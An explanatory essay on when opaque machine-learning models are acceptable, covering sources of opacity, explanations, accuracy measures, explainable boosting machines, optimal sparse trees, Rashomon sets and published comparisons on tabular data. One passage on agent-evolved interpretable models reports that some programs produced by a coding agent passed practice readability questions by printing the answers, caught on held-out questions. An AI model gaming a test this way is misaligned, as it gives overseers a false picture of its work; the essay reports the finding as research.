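# Trading Model Performance Against Explanation: When Opaque AI Is Acceptable and How to Design for It

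## What makes a model opaque and what explanations are for

Machine learning is a way of building software from examples. A developer chooses a general form of model, and a training procedure adjusts the model's numerical settings, called parameters, until the outputs match the outcomes recorded in past data. Banks use such models to estimate who will repay a loan, hospitals use them to read scans, and American courts use risk scores, some of them built this way, to estimate who will be arrested again. Some models are small enough to write on an index card. Others have hundreds of millions of parameters or more, and nobody, including the people who trained them, can trace how a given input leads to a given output. A model that people cannot follow is usually called a black box.

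On some tasks, black-box models predict better than models a person can understand, so whoever deploys a model has to decide how much performance to give up for one that is understandable. How often this choice arises is disputed. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) calls the necessity of this trade-off a myth.

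### One loan decision, made twice

Suppose a bank uses the invented table below to decide on personal loans. Every applicant starts at zero points, and the bank approves anyone who reaches 60.

| Fact about the applicant | Points |
|---|---|
| No late payment in the past two years | +30 |
| One or two late payments in the past two years | +10 |
| Debt repayments below 30% of income | +25 |
| Debt repayments between 30% and 45% of income | +10 |
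| Same employer for at least two years | +15 |
| Oldest account more than five years old | +15 |
| Less than half of the card limit in use | +10 |
| Savings of at least one month's income | +10 |
| Three or more loan applications in the past six months | −15 |
| A default in the past five years | −30 |

An applicant with one late payment, repayments at 35% of income, a steady job, an old account, no savings and a nearly full credit card scores 10 + 10 + 15 + 15 = 50, and the bank refuses her application. She can check the sum and see that paying the card down to below half its limit would have got her approved.

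Now the bank replaces the table with a large neural network, a model that passes numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic. The network takes in her raw transaction history and outputs a probability of default. *Your Spending Needs Attention* (Braithwaite, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar system in use at the digital bank Nubank, with 330 million parameters. It turns each payment into short codes for direction, size and date, followed by the words of its description. A second network handles conventional columns such as credit bureau scores, and Nubank uses the combined model for credit decisions for over 100 million customers.

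Carlos Zednik's *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) examines what each person around a loan system of this general sort needs to know. The applicant cannot find out which facts counted against her, so she can neither spot a mistake in her record nor tell what to change. The loan officer receives a number, say 0.794, and may know that it means high risk, but cannot tell what produced it or how far to adjust it for something outside the data, such as a signed contract for a better job. The developer has every parameter but cannot tell which intermediate quantities carry the effect of, for instance, a run of cash withdrawals, which makes it hard to repair one fault without disturbing something else. The regulator cannot tell by inspecting the network whether it associates a foreign birthplace with high risk. With the points table, the regulator would see at once that birthplace is not scored,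 but would still have to test the table on real applicants to learn whether the line about old accounts disadvantages recent immigrants.

### Where opacity comes from

These four people lack different knowledge, so opacity is always relative to someone. Zednik takes this point from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who calls a system opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all the elements that matter for explaining it. Which elements matter depends on the person's role. The applicant would learn nothing from a printout of 330 million parameters, and the developer would not learn much.

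Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, separates three causes of opacity: deliberate secrecy by companies or states, technical illiteracy, and the characteristics of machine-learning algorithms together with the scale at which they operate. Each cause has its own remedy, and replacing the model addresses only the third.

Secrecy can make even a simple model opaque. If the bank kept its ten-line table secret, the applicant would know as little about it as she does about the network. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. Experts designed it from surveys, and its documentation suggests that it would be an interpretable model if the company published it. It is closed because it is a trade secret, so the remedy is to disclose it. But secrecy and complexity also reinforce each other. Rudin points out that a firm that charges for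 each prediction could lose its profits to a free model with a few rules, so it has little reason to look for one.

When a model is opaque to users because they lack training, they need teaching or better labels on the output. An officer who has never learned that 0.794 is a high score will not understand it, whatever model produced it. A simpler model reduces the teaching needed but does not eliminate it, since people can also misread a points table.

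Changing the model can reduce only the opacity that comes from its scale and form, and even then the type of model matters less than one might expect. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) argues that a linear model with very many inputs, an unwieldy list of rules or a very deep decision tree (a flowchart of yes-or-no questions) can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. If the bank's table grew to ten thousand lines, each line would still be readable, but the applicant would be no better off than with the network.

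### Reading a model and explaining it afterwards

There are two ways to give people the reasons behind an output. The bank can build an interpretable model, restricting its form in advance so that a person can read the actual reasoning from it, as with the points table. Or it can train whatever predicts best and then use a separate method to compute a post-hoc explanation of the model's behaviour. Usage in the field is loose. *Transparent AI* (Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) reserves "interpretability" for how a model functions internally and "explainability" for why it made a particular decision. *Managing explanations* (2025), a Bank for International Settlements paper on financial regulation, defines explainability as the extent to which a model's output can be explained to a human, which covers both.

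Lipton notes that post-hoc explanation is attractive because it leaves predictive performance untouched. But it sacrifices some fidelity, the closeness of the explanation to what the model computes. Rudin argues that fidelity can never be perfect, because an explanation that matched the model everywhere would be an equivalent model, and nobody would then need the original. An explanation can also match the outputs and misdescribe the computation. Suppose a model predicts rearrest from age and criminal history, both of which correlate with race in the data. A rule that predicts from race alone might reproduce many of the model's outputs, but it would be wrong as an account of how the model produced them. Rudin's argument is sound against explanations that stand in for the whole model. It has less force against a narrower statement, such as that an applicant would have qualified with $1,000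 less debt, which anyone with access to the model can check by running it again.

"Interpretable" needs splitting up as well. Lipton distinguishes three senses of transparency.

- **Simulatability** is a property of the whole model: a person can take the inputs and the parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every step to the output. The applicant did this with the points table.
- **Decomposability** concerns the parts. Each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning of its own. The ten-thousand-line table would pass this test and fail the previous one. A short formula whose inputs are anonymous or heavily processed quantities would do the reverse.
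- **Algorithmic transparency** concerns the training procedure. For a linear model, mathematicians can prove that training settles on a unique solution, even for data nobody has yet collected. For deep neural networks (those with many layers) Lipton found no such guarantee.

Decomposability is easy to overrate. Lipton observes that in a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the other inputs include old age, infancy and weak immunity. A reader can easily read the weight but would be wrong to interpret it as the effect of the vaccine.

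Researchers still sort models by this scheme, though the definitions have drifted somewhat. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a comparison of interpretable models, limits the depth of its decision trees to keep them simulatable, but it describes algorithmic transparency as having an open mathematical process from input to output. Taken literally, that description would include a neural network with published parameters, so a claim of "transparency" tells readers little unless they know which sense is meant. Lipton adds that humans have none of the three kinds of transparency. The loan officer whom the points table replaced could give reasons for a refusal, but those were also post-hoc explanations.

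### What an explanation is for

Developers typically score a model only by comparing its predictions with known outcomes. In Lipton's account, people ask for explanations when that comparison leaves out something they care about, and what it leaves out varies.

One use of explanations is finding errors. Lipton retells a case from Caruana and colleagues (2015), whose model of death from pneumonia assigned lower risk to patients who also had asthma. The pattern was real because hospitals treated asthmatic patients more aggressively, and more of them survived. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have withdrawn the treatment that produced the pattern. To catch this, a developer needs to see how the model uses asthma across all patients. An explanation of one patient's score would probably not reveal the problem.

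Lipton argues that people can contest a decision only if its explanation rests on claims that could be shown to be false, and if there is a way to change the decision when they are. Often the most useful explanation is a list of the facts the model used. COMPAS uses more than 130 entries for each person, and Rudin calculates that if typists get 1% of entries wrong, more than half of all forms contain a mistake. A defendant who is shown her entries can correct a wrong one without understanding the formula.

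A loan officer or judge who supervises a model has to know when to overrule it, so they need to know what the model leaves out as much as what it uses. COMPAS does not account for the seriousness of the current crime. Judges are supposed to factor that in themselves, but Rudin suspects that many do not know it is missing.

Scientists want to learn about the world, so a faithful account of the model is only a start. The points table gives points for two years with the same employer, but staying in a job may not make people repay, since both may result from good health or a stable family. A model's associations can suggest hypotheses, but testing them requires experiments or other causal evidence.

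A counterfactual explanation, which describes a small change to the input that would reverse the decision, suits an applicant who just wants to get the loan next time. It is of little use to a regulator who wants to know how the model treats thousands of people. It can also work against the bank, because the applicant with the nearly full card could gain her ten points by asking for a higher limit and spending exactly as before. Lipton describes the same manoeuvre with American credit scores and notes that it does not improve a person's ability to repay.

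An explanation that serves one purpose well may therefore be useless or harmful for another. Zednik also argues that applicants, officers and regulators mostly ask why an output is what it is, in terms of incomes, debts and birthplaces, and that answering them may not require examining the network's internal workings. Developers, by contrast, do need to know how the network works inside.

### Measuring performance

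A black box and an interpretable model should be compared on data that played no part in training, because a flexible model can memorise its training examples and then fail on new customers. Developers therefore hold some cases back for testing. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compared 33 methods on 14 sets of loan records, dividing each set into five parts and using each part in turn as the test.

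The share of correct predictions is a poor measure of how well a model predicts loan defaults. In one of those 14 sets, 9.3% of borrowers defaulted, so a rule that predicts repayment for everybody would be right 90.7% of the time and would identify no defaulters. The common alternative is AUROC (often written AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen positive case, here a defaulter, gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. Suppose two defaulters score 0.8 and 0.4 and three repayers score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The defaulter has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The best method in the comparison, a pretrained neural network for tables called TabPFN-3, averaged 0.764.

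Small differences in AUROC can matter commercially. Nubank's network improved AUROC by a relative 1.25%, which would raise a score of 0.750 to about 0.759. Braithwaite and colleagues say this is three times the gain from a typical successful model upgrade. Their baseline was a large ensemble of decision trees, which is also hard to follow, so the figure does not measure what a bank would gain by replacing a points table.

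AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't measure whether the predicted probabilities are accurate. A model that halved every probability would keep its AUROC but badly mislead a bank about its expected losses. TabPFN-3 showed a milder form of this error, predicting too few defaults in all 14 datasets, by 1.42 percentage points on average. Logistic regression, a much older method that turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability, was off by only 0.08 points on average. The ranking may be enough for deciding whom to approve, but setting aside reserves also requires accurate probabilities. Baesens and colleagues note that a separate recalibration step can correct such errors.

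A held-out test is also a poor guide to how a model will perform after conditions change. Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Rudin cites a neural network for chest X-rays that relied on the word "portable" printed on some images, which describes the equipment and not the patient's anatomy. Such a model can do well on held-out images from the same hospitals but lose much of its accuracy when a hospital buys new machines. Using a model can also cause the shift, as in the asthma case or when borrowers learn to game a score.

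Explanations are one of several defences against this. Nubank's network predicts whether a customer will be seriously late with a payment six months ahead, so its training data can never include the latest transactions. Braithwaite and colleagues tested it on periods later than its training data and found that its advantage held over six further months. They also monitor every input field for drift. By comparing current records with old snapshots, they found a fault without having to interpret the network. Early repayments altered the timestamps of past transactions, which leaked future information into the training data.

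### Applications prone to opacity

Developers have much stronger reasons to use black boxes for some tasks than for others, usually because of the inputs. Each line of the points table uses a column that already means something, such as income or late payments. A pixel is a single brightness value whose meaning depends on thousands of neighbours, so a points table over pixels would be unreadable and inaccurate. Sound and text pose the same problem. Baesens and colleagues describe deep learning as the uncontested leader for language and images, whereas ensembles of decision trees have long been the standard for tables of loan data. Rudin also acknowledges deep learning's major performance gains in computer vision, but expects little difference between methods when the columns are meaningful.

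People can build meaningful columns from raw data, as credit analysts have always done. Lipton points out that a simple model may then need such heavily engineered inputs that its parts lose their plain meaning. The columns also don't always capture everything useful in the raw data. In a smaller experiment at Nubank, using only the hand-made columns gave an AUROC 0.96% below that of the combined system, while using only the raw transactions gave one 2.83% below.

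Interactions between features can also make a model opaque. Two features interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other. For example, a large cash withdrawal may be harmless in a month with a salary payment but a warning sign in a month without one. The points table can't represent this because each line adds its points regardless of the rest. A few such exceptions would fit on the card, but Nubank's 291 columns form 42,195 possible pairs and more than four million possible triples. If many of these matter a little, no short list can include them all.

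Open-ended outputs are even harder to explain. A loan model produces one number, so explaining it means explaining why that number is high or low. A language model that writes a letter to the refused applicant makes a long series of word choices, each dependent on the earlier ones, so there is no single quantity to divide into points. A reader may want reasons for the letter's tone, for a factual claim or for something it left out.

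Lending is a borderline case because a bank can model it with ten columns of data or with several years of raw transactions. How prone an application is to opacity therefore depends partly on which data its designers choose.

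## Why an interpretable model can lose accuracy, and how such models are built

After a bank chooses its data, it has to choose a form of model. Requiring a form that people can read excludes some models, possibly including the most accurate one. How much accuracy the bank loses depends on which form it requires, how much data it has and how well it can search for a good model of that form.

### Three sources of the gap

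Call a set of candidate models a class. Let F be a large class and G a restricted class inside it, such as all points tables of at most ten lines. Write L(f) for the average error of model f on new cases. The accuracy gap between the two classes is then

gap = (lowest L(g) for any g in G) − (lowest L(f) for any f in F).

The gap cannot be negative, because every model in G also belongs to F. But nobody can observe these two minima. A developer can only compare two models that she has actually trained, and each of them falls short of the best in its class. The measured gap therefore has three parts:

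measured gap = difference in what the classes can express + difference in what they lose to limited data + difference in what the search fails to find.

The first part is the formal gap and always counts against the restricted class.

The second part often favours the less flexible class, because a more flexible one can fit more chance patterns in the training sample. The number of parameters is only a rough guide to this risk of overfitting. *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Crook, Schlüter and Speith, 2023) cites theoretical work suggesting that neural networks often do not overfit even when they have more parameters than training examples.

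The third part tends to put interpretable models at a disadvantage, because choosing the best whole-number points or the best short tree is a hard combinatorial problem, while developers can train a neural network through many small adjustments that reduce its error. Rudin warns that developers can easily misattribute this loss. An older tree-growing method may use 200 conditions where five would predict as well, and a developer who sees only the 200 may blame the model class for a failure of the algorithm.

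### What an additive model cannot express

An additive model has the form

prediction = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₘ(xₘ),

where β₀ is a constant and each f is a curve that depends on one feature. For a yes-or-no outcome, a final step converts the sum into a probability. The bank's points table is a crude additive model whose curves are flat steps. The curves may bend in any way, but the contribution of one feature never depends on the value of another.

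A small example shows what this rules out. Let x₁ and x₂ each be +1 or −1, independently and with equal probability.

| x₁ | x₂ | y = x₁·x₂ | y = x₁ + x₂ + 0.5·x₁·x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | +2.5 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | −0.5 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | −0.5 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | −1.5 |

The first example is y = x₁·x₂. When x₁ is +1, y is +1 as often as −1, so its average is 0. The same holds for every other value of either feature, so the best additive model predicts 0 everywhere and explains none of the variance. More flexible curves would not help, because any additive model's predictions for the first and last rows must add up to the same total as its predictions for the two middle rows, whereas the true totals are +2 and −2. Adding a single term that depends on both features, f₁₂(x₁, x₂) = x₁·x₂, explains all of the variance.

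Interactions in real data are usually milder, as in the last column. The components x₁, x₂ and 0.5·x₁·x₂ are uncorrelated and have variances of 1, 1 and 0.25, for a total of 2.25. The best additive model, x₁ + x₂, leaves 0.25/2.25, or about 11%, of the variance unexplained.

Even then, the additive model may predict better in practice. Suppose random noise with variance 9 is added to the last column, and a developer fits both models by least squares to n cases spread evenly over the four rows. Each estimated coefficient adds 9/n to the expected squared error. The additive model has three coefficients (a constant and two slopes), so its error beyond the unavoidable noise is 0.25 + 27/n. The model with the pair term has four, so its error is 36/n. The additive model has the lower error with 20 cases (1.60 versus 1.80) but the higher error with 200 (0.385 versus 0.18). The break-even point is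 36 cases, and it rises in proportion to the noise variance.

### Explainable boosting machines

The explainable boosting machine (EBM), developed at Microsoft Research, is an additive model that can also include terms for pairs of features. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (Liyanage and Thayasivam, 2025) describes how it learns the curve for each feature.

Training starts from a constant prediction. The algorithm fits a very small decision tree to the errors, using only the first feature. Suppose 10% of borrowers default, but the rate is 22% among the quarter of borrowers with a late payment and 6% among the rest. Leaving aside the conversion to probabilities, the tree's correction would add 12 percentage points to the predicted risk of the first group and subtract 4 from that of the second. The algorithm applies only a small fraction of this correction, called the learning rate.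 At a rate of 0.01, the predictions change by +0.12 and −0.04 points. The algorithm then fits a small tree to the remaining errors using the next feature, such as debt relative to income. After the last feature, it returns to the first, and it may repeat the cycle hundreds or thousands of times.

The small steps matter when features overlap. For example, borrowers with high debts also tend to pay late. If the algorithm made the full correction at once, it would credit nearly all of the shared effect to whichever feature came first. Taking turns in small steps divides the effect more evenly. At the end, the algorithm adds up all the trees that used the same feature into one curve, which the software stores as a lookup table.

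The algorithm then ranks pairs of features by how much of the remaining error each could remove, keeps the top ones, and learns a small two-way table for each by the same kind of boosting. It repeats the procedure on different subsamples of the data and averages the results, which makes the curves more stable. To explain a prediction, a user looks up one number for each feature and each selected pair. These numbers add up exactly to the model's score, so the explanation has perfect fidelity.

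The number of pairs is the main setting that controls an EBM's trade-off between accuracy and ease of reading. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, compared EBMs with and without pairs on six datasets. On hourly counts of bicycle rentals, pairs reduced the root mean squared error from 99.8 rentals to 49.4, plausibly because the effect of the hour depends on whether people are going to work that day. On a set of diabetes indicators, pairs raised AUROC only from 0.829 to 0.831. Pairs also give people more to read. The default setting allows five per feature, so a model of the bicycle data, which has 13 columns, can have up to 65 two-way tables on top of its 13 curves.

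The other setting is smoothness, which the developer can increase by dividing each column into fewer intervals, allowing fewer leaves per tree, or averaging over more subsamples. A smoother curve is easier to check and less likely to fit noise, but it may flatten a real jump.

### The pneumonia model

Caruana and colleagues applied an additive model with pair terms, a forerunner of today's EBM, to the pneumonia records described earlier. They wanted to find patients who could safely be treated at home. Researchers on an earlier project in the 1990s had trained several kinds of model for this task, and a neural network predicted best. A separate method that learned readable rules picked up the misleading asthma pattern, which doctors recognised. The researchers then decided against using the network on patients because it had probably learned the same pattern, and nobody could tell what other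 misleading patterns it had learned.

In the additive model, asthma had its own term, so the developers could see the false protective effect as a negative contribution to risk. They could set that term to zero or ask doctors to correct it. Deleting the asthma column and retraining would have been less safe, because other columns correlated with asthma could have absorbed part of the effect.

A held-out test would not have exposed the fault, because a model that uses the pattern also does better on held-out records. Correcting the term could make measured accuracy slightly worse. Part of a black box's measured advantage may come from patterns like this one, which a hospital would want to remove. An additive model helps only if someone who knows the subject looks at the right curve. Asthma was a yes-or-no column with a familiar meaning, and the same error would have been much easier to miss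 if it had been spread over several of 65 two-way tables.

### Optimal sparse decision trees

Decision trees restrict a model differently. A tree puts each case through a series of yes-or-no tests that lead to a leaf, which holds the prediction. Trees handle interactions well, and one with four leaves reproduces y = x₁·x₂ exactly. But they are bad at sums. If ten features each add +1 or −1 to the outcome, an additive model needs ten terms, while a tree that gives the exact total needs a leaf for each of the 1,024 combinations. The formal gap depends on how well the form suits the task, so a developer who has tried only one interpretable form hasn't measured how much accuracy an interpretable model has to lose.

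Decision trees are usually grown greedily. The CART algorithm of 1984 chooses the best single split of the data, then the best split within each part, and never revisits a choice. This can fail completely on y = x₁·x₂, even though a four-leaf tree fits it perfectly. Splitting on either x₁ or x₂ leaves each half evenly mixed, so no first split reduces the error, and an algorithm that requires an immediate gain stops there. The resulting loss of accuracy belongs to the third part of the gap.

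Newer algorithms look for the best tree as a whole. In the formulation that Rudin uses for logical models of this kind, they minimise

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of leaves).

The setting λ is the penalty for each leaf. At λ = 0.01, an additional leaf is added only if it corrects at least 1% of the training cases. Raising λ gives a shorter tree that usually fits less well, so λ controls the trade-off between simplicity and fit.

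Listing every possible tree would take far too long, so the algorithms discard most of them without examining them. The search keeps the best complete tree found so far. For each partly built tree, it calculates the lowest penalised error that any completion could achieve. If that is worse than the current best, it discards the partial tree and every tree that could grow from it. The penalty also rules out some splits. With 1,000 cases and λ = 0.01, an extra leaf has to correct ten cases to offset its penalty, so a leaf with fewer than ten errors is never worth splitting. When no candidates remain, the best tree found is provably the best for the training data at that λ, though not necessarily for new data.

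Rudin's group developed CORELS, which applies the same idea to lists of if-then rules. On records from Broward County, Florida, it found the optimal three-rule list in under a minute. The list predicts rearrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. Rudin reports that it is as accurate as COMPAS, the commercial score with more than 130 inputs. A related algorithm, RiskSLIM, builds points tables. It restricts the points to whole numbers from −10 to 10 and penalizes each line. It can solve problems with a moderate number of columns within minutes, whereas one of Rudin's collaborators had spent months trying to build such a table by hand.

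### The Rashomon set

These searches can be expensive, and a developer would like to know beforehand whether there is anything to find. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, approach this by asking how many good models a dataset allows. They define the Rashomon set as all models f in a class that satisfy

error of f on the training data ≤ error of the best model on the training data + θ,

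where θ is a small margin. If the best model misclassifies 20% of cases and θ is 0.01, the set contains every model that misclassifies at most 21%. The statistician Leo Breiman took the name from Kurosawa's film, in which four characters give different accounts of the same crimes. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the whole class that belongs to the set.

Models with similar accuracy can rely on the same feature to quite different degrees. Liyanage and Thayasivam tuned an EBM that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000, first with default settings and then with a penalty for unequal treatment of men and women. Sex dropped from the fourth most important feature to the tenth, while AUROC stayed at about 0.93.

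If a class contains many good models, a simple one is more likely to be among them. Semenova and colleagues illustrate this with a class of 100,000 models, of which 1% are good. If the simple models are a random sample from the class, 526 of them are enough for a 99% guarantee that the best simple model comes close to the best model overall. If only 0.1% are good, 5,156 are needed. Simple models are not a random sample, and Semenova and colleagues call the assumption artificial. Their second theorem replaces it with two conditions. Small changes to a model must change its error only slightly, and every good model must have a simple model close to it. The second condition nearly assumes the conclusion, and they concede that most such conditions are hard to verify in practice. A developer can instead train several standard methods and compare their performance. If very different methods perform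 about equally well, the class probably contains many good models (a large Rashomon set), and it is worth searching for a simple one.

Why should the set be large in the first place? Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, point to randomness in the outcome. Whether a borrower defaults depends partly on events that no column records, such as a layoff next spring. The simplest version of this idea flips each recorded outcome with probability ρ. A model whose error was e then has a measured error of

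e(1 − ρ) + (1 − e)ρ.

With ρ = 0.2, a model with 5% error has a measured error of 23%, and one with 10% error has a measured error of 26%, so the difference shrinks from five percentage points to three. Noise of this kind multiplies every difference in error by 1 − 2ρ, so more models fall within a fixed margin of the best.

The paper's main argument has four steps: noise makes each model's error vary more from sample to sample; training results then become a worse guide to results on new data; developers notice this in validation and move to a simpler class; and in that class, a larger share of the models is good. The authors prove the first step for several types of noise and the last for decision trees under stated assumptions. In experiments, when they added noise to four real datasets, the trees chosen through validation were shallower. Across 19 datasets, the Rashomon ratio fell as the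 class became more complex. They acknowledge that the link between noise and large Rashomon sets rests mostly on experiments.

*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) concludes that noisy labels force the developer to simplify, even if a complex process generated the data. That holds for a given amount of data. In the earlier example, noise with variance 9 justified leaving out the pair term only for samples below 36 cases, so a bank with tens of millions of customers can support far more complexity than a hospital with a thousand patients. A simpler model also isn't always readable. In one of the 2023 experiments, noise reduced the best number of trees in a boosted ensemble, but an ensemble of 200 trees is no easier to follow than one of 500.

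### Is the trade-off a myth?

Rudin builds a broader case on these results. She criticises a widely reproduced diagram from DARPA, the American defence research agency, that shows accuracy falling smoothly as models become easier to explain. The curve is not based on data. She argues that a fair test would compare a black box with the best current interpretable method, whereas critics of interpretable models may be comparing a recent neural network with a tree algorithm from 1984.

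Rudin's main example of a fair comparison is a 2018 contest run by the credit-scoring company FICO. The organisers told entrants to build a black box that predicts default and then explain it. Her team submitted an additive model instead and won one of the prizes, and she reports no difference in performance between interpretable models and explained black boxes on that data.

Rudin also objects to comparing methods on a fixed dataset. She worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid from repair tickets and cable records, some of them more than a century old. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. Larger gains came when engineers could read a model, spot what was wrong with it and correct the data. In an AIhub interview, *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity* (2026), Rudin recalls that the black box she tried first recommended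 repairs that made no sense, and that the readable models ended up more accurate. This is a persuasive account of how projects go, but the readable model in this comparison had the benefit of months of expert correction.

Crook and colleagues accept much of this but think the trade-off is real for some tasks. Their strongest evidence is the history of computer vision and language processing, where researchers designed features by hand for decades and got poor results until neural networks learned their own features. People recognise faces easily but cannot write down the rules in terms of pixels. When the useful patterns are numerous and hard to put into words, a developer cannot build them into a points table.

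The Rashomon argument faces three objections. First, nobody has shown that Rashomon sets are large in every domain, or that large ones must contain simple models. Second, a tree or additive model that is large enough to be accurate may be too large to read. Third, proving that a good simple model exists does not provide a way to find it, since even finding an optimal tree is computationally hard in the worst case.

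The noise paper, which appeared a few months later, answers part of the first objection for data about people, where outcomes are uncertain. It helps little with photographs of cats and dogs, whose labels are nearly always right. The second objection still stands, and the search algorithms only weaken the third for small tables. Rudin claimed only that accurate interpretable models often exist and that the trade-off is not necessary, which is compatible with Crook and colleagues' claim that it occurs in some tasks. She also expects that some forms of interpretability are possible in vision without losing accuracy. She told AIhub that nobody currently knows how to make large language models interpretable, because nobody knows what that would mean.

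A more practical disagreement concerns labour. Building a good interpretable model takes people who know the subject and people who know the methods, and Rudin admits that many organisations have no analysts with the training. Crook and colleagues therefore add time as a third dimension of the trade-off. With a fixed amount of it, a developer may have to give up performance for explainability, but with more time she may improve both. They add that a fair comparison would give the black box equal resources, including time for experts to examine its internal workings. *Stop comparing spells*, a defence of mechanistic reasoning in medicine, instead argues that differences in performance often reflect too little investment in the readable model. Its example is a readable model that detects 75% of imminent cardiac arrests and an opaque one that detects 85%. Underinvestment may explain the gap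 in many published comparisons, but a hospital that has to choose this year can't use a model that nobody has built yet.

### Can anyone read the result?

All of this assumes that people can read a model from an interpretable class correctly, but even a short decision tree can mislead them. Suppose a loan tree first checks whether the applicant has an old account, then checks for a past default on both branches, and refuses everyone who has defaulted. An applicant with an old account and a default would see both facts on her path through the tree, although the default alone determined the refusal. Penalising the number of leaves would favour a simpler tree here, but *No silver bullet* argues that reasons read by hand from interpretable models can in general contain any number of redundant features. It proposes using software to calculate a minimal set of sufficient reasons, which is fast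 for decision trees and rule lists.

Koike makes a similar complaint about additive models. The curves and two-way tables of an EBM are often too jagged for an expert to compare with what she knows about the subject. An EBM trained on Titanic passenger records learned irregular curves for age and fare, and even with very few feature pairs it produced more plots than a reader could easily take in.

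In his alternative, the bivariate additive model (BAM), each term can only be a single smooth hill or valley over two features. Eight numbers describe it: the height, two coordinates for the centre, an angle, and four widths, one for each direction along its two axes. During training, each term starts with a blend of all features and gradually narrows to two. The Titanic model has three terms, so it can be drawn as three small maps. The first peaks at women in first class. For one passenger, the constant and the three terms are −0.010, 0.005, −2.012 and 0.097, which add up to −1.92, or a survival probability of about 13%.

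The accuracy lost for this readability varies with the data. On the bicycle rentals, a BAM with 15 terms had an error of 66.0, compared with 99.8 for an EBM without pairs and 49.4 for an EBM with them. Koike describes BAM's accuracy as comparable to that of additive models without pairs. It was better than the EBM without pairs on two of the six datasets and worse on four, and on the diabetes data it did no better than logistic regression. Adding terms generally improves accuracy, so the number of terms is another way to adjust the trade-off. BAM will also smooth over abrupt changes that an EBM's ragged curve may show, such as a jump in risk at the age where hospitals change their treatment. Koike compared the plots himself and did not test whether other readers understand a BAM better.

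In *AGENTIC-IMODELS*, Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) design models to be read by AI agents that analyse data, instead of by people. They told a coding agent, such as Claude Code, to keep rewriting a small program that trains a model and prints it as text. After each change, they scored the model's predictions on 65 datasets and its readability on 43 questions. A language model had to answer the questions using only the printed text, working out, for example, what the model would predict for a given case or which input would produce a given output. They held back another 157 questions for a final check.

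Existing methods showed a clear trade-off. TabPFN, the pretrained network for tables, predicted best, but the language model answered only 17% of the final questions about it correctly, compared with 69% for ordinary linear regression. One of the evolved models, HingeEBM, predicted almost as well as TabPFN and reached 71%. The authors estimate that three months of a $100 subscription would pay for repeating the Claude Code experiments. If the cost is similarly low elsewhere, that weakens the objection that interpretable models take too much expert time, at least for the programming.

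The near-tie with TabPFN calls for some caution because the authors cut every dataset to at most 1,000 rows, and small datasets penalise flexible models most. Some evolved programs also scored well on the 43 practice questions by printing the answers, which the authors discovered when those programs did much worse on the other 157.

In eight of the ten successful models that Singh and colleagues examined closely, the agent had designed the printed text separately from the predictor. For example, HingeEBM prints a single slope for a feature even where the underlying model uses a bent line. The text is therefore a simplified summary of the model, much like a post-hoc explanation, and its fidelity is not guaranteed. The summaries are still useful. When Singh and colleagues gave four data-analysis agents a package of ten evolved models, the agents' scores on a set of expert-designed research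 questions rose by 8% to 73%, with the weakest agents gaining most. They ran no tests with people, and they say it is unclear how well their measure reflects what a human reader would understand.

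## Measured accuracy gaps on tabular data

Researchers have measured the accuracy gap between interpretable and opaque models on tabular data many times. Several teams found little or no gap, but the leading public leaderboard now places the best-known interpretable model far behind the top models. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the teams compared different models on different data, and some counted how often each model won while others measured by how much.

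### Studies that found little or no gap

In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024) compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common alternatives. Two of the alternatives, a linear model and a decision tree, were also interpretable. The other five were black boxes: random forests (which average many trees), XGBoost and CatBoost (which add up trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones) and two neural networks. The models predicted a category in ten tables and a quantity in ten others. The team tuned every model through an extensive search, for 68,500 runs in all. They concluded that there is no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability on tabular data, though this doesn't imply that an additive model was the most accurate on each of the 20 tables.

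INSEAD Knowledge's *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?* describes a similar result for a narrower definition of readability, which includes only a few simple rules, a small tree or a linear model with few parameters. Switching to a more explainable model did not reduce accuracy on almost 70% of nearly 100 classification datasets, but it did on the rest.

Doohan, Kook and Burke (2026), in *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications*, instead collected results that others had published. They found 143 peer-reviewed papers, covering 430 datasets, that tested an additive model and a neural network on the same real data and reported performance on unseen cases. Neither type of model was consistently better on the three most frequently reported measures, including AUROC. Neural networks tended to do better on datasets with more rows or more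 columns, although this advantage narrowed over time.

The review has a large sample, but the models it compares are somewhat dated. Most of the networks were of the simplest kind, and analysts often leave interactions, which are hard to estimate, out of traditional additive models. The review did not cover boosted trees, which are usually stronger on tabular data. Many papers also did not report network size or data characteristics, which weakens the evidence on when networks perform better.

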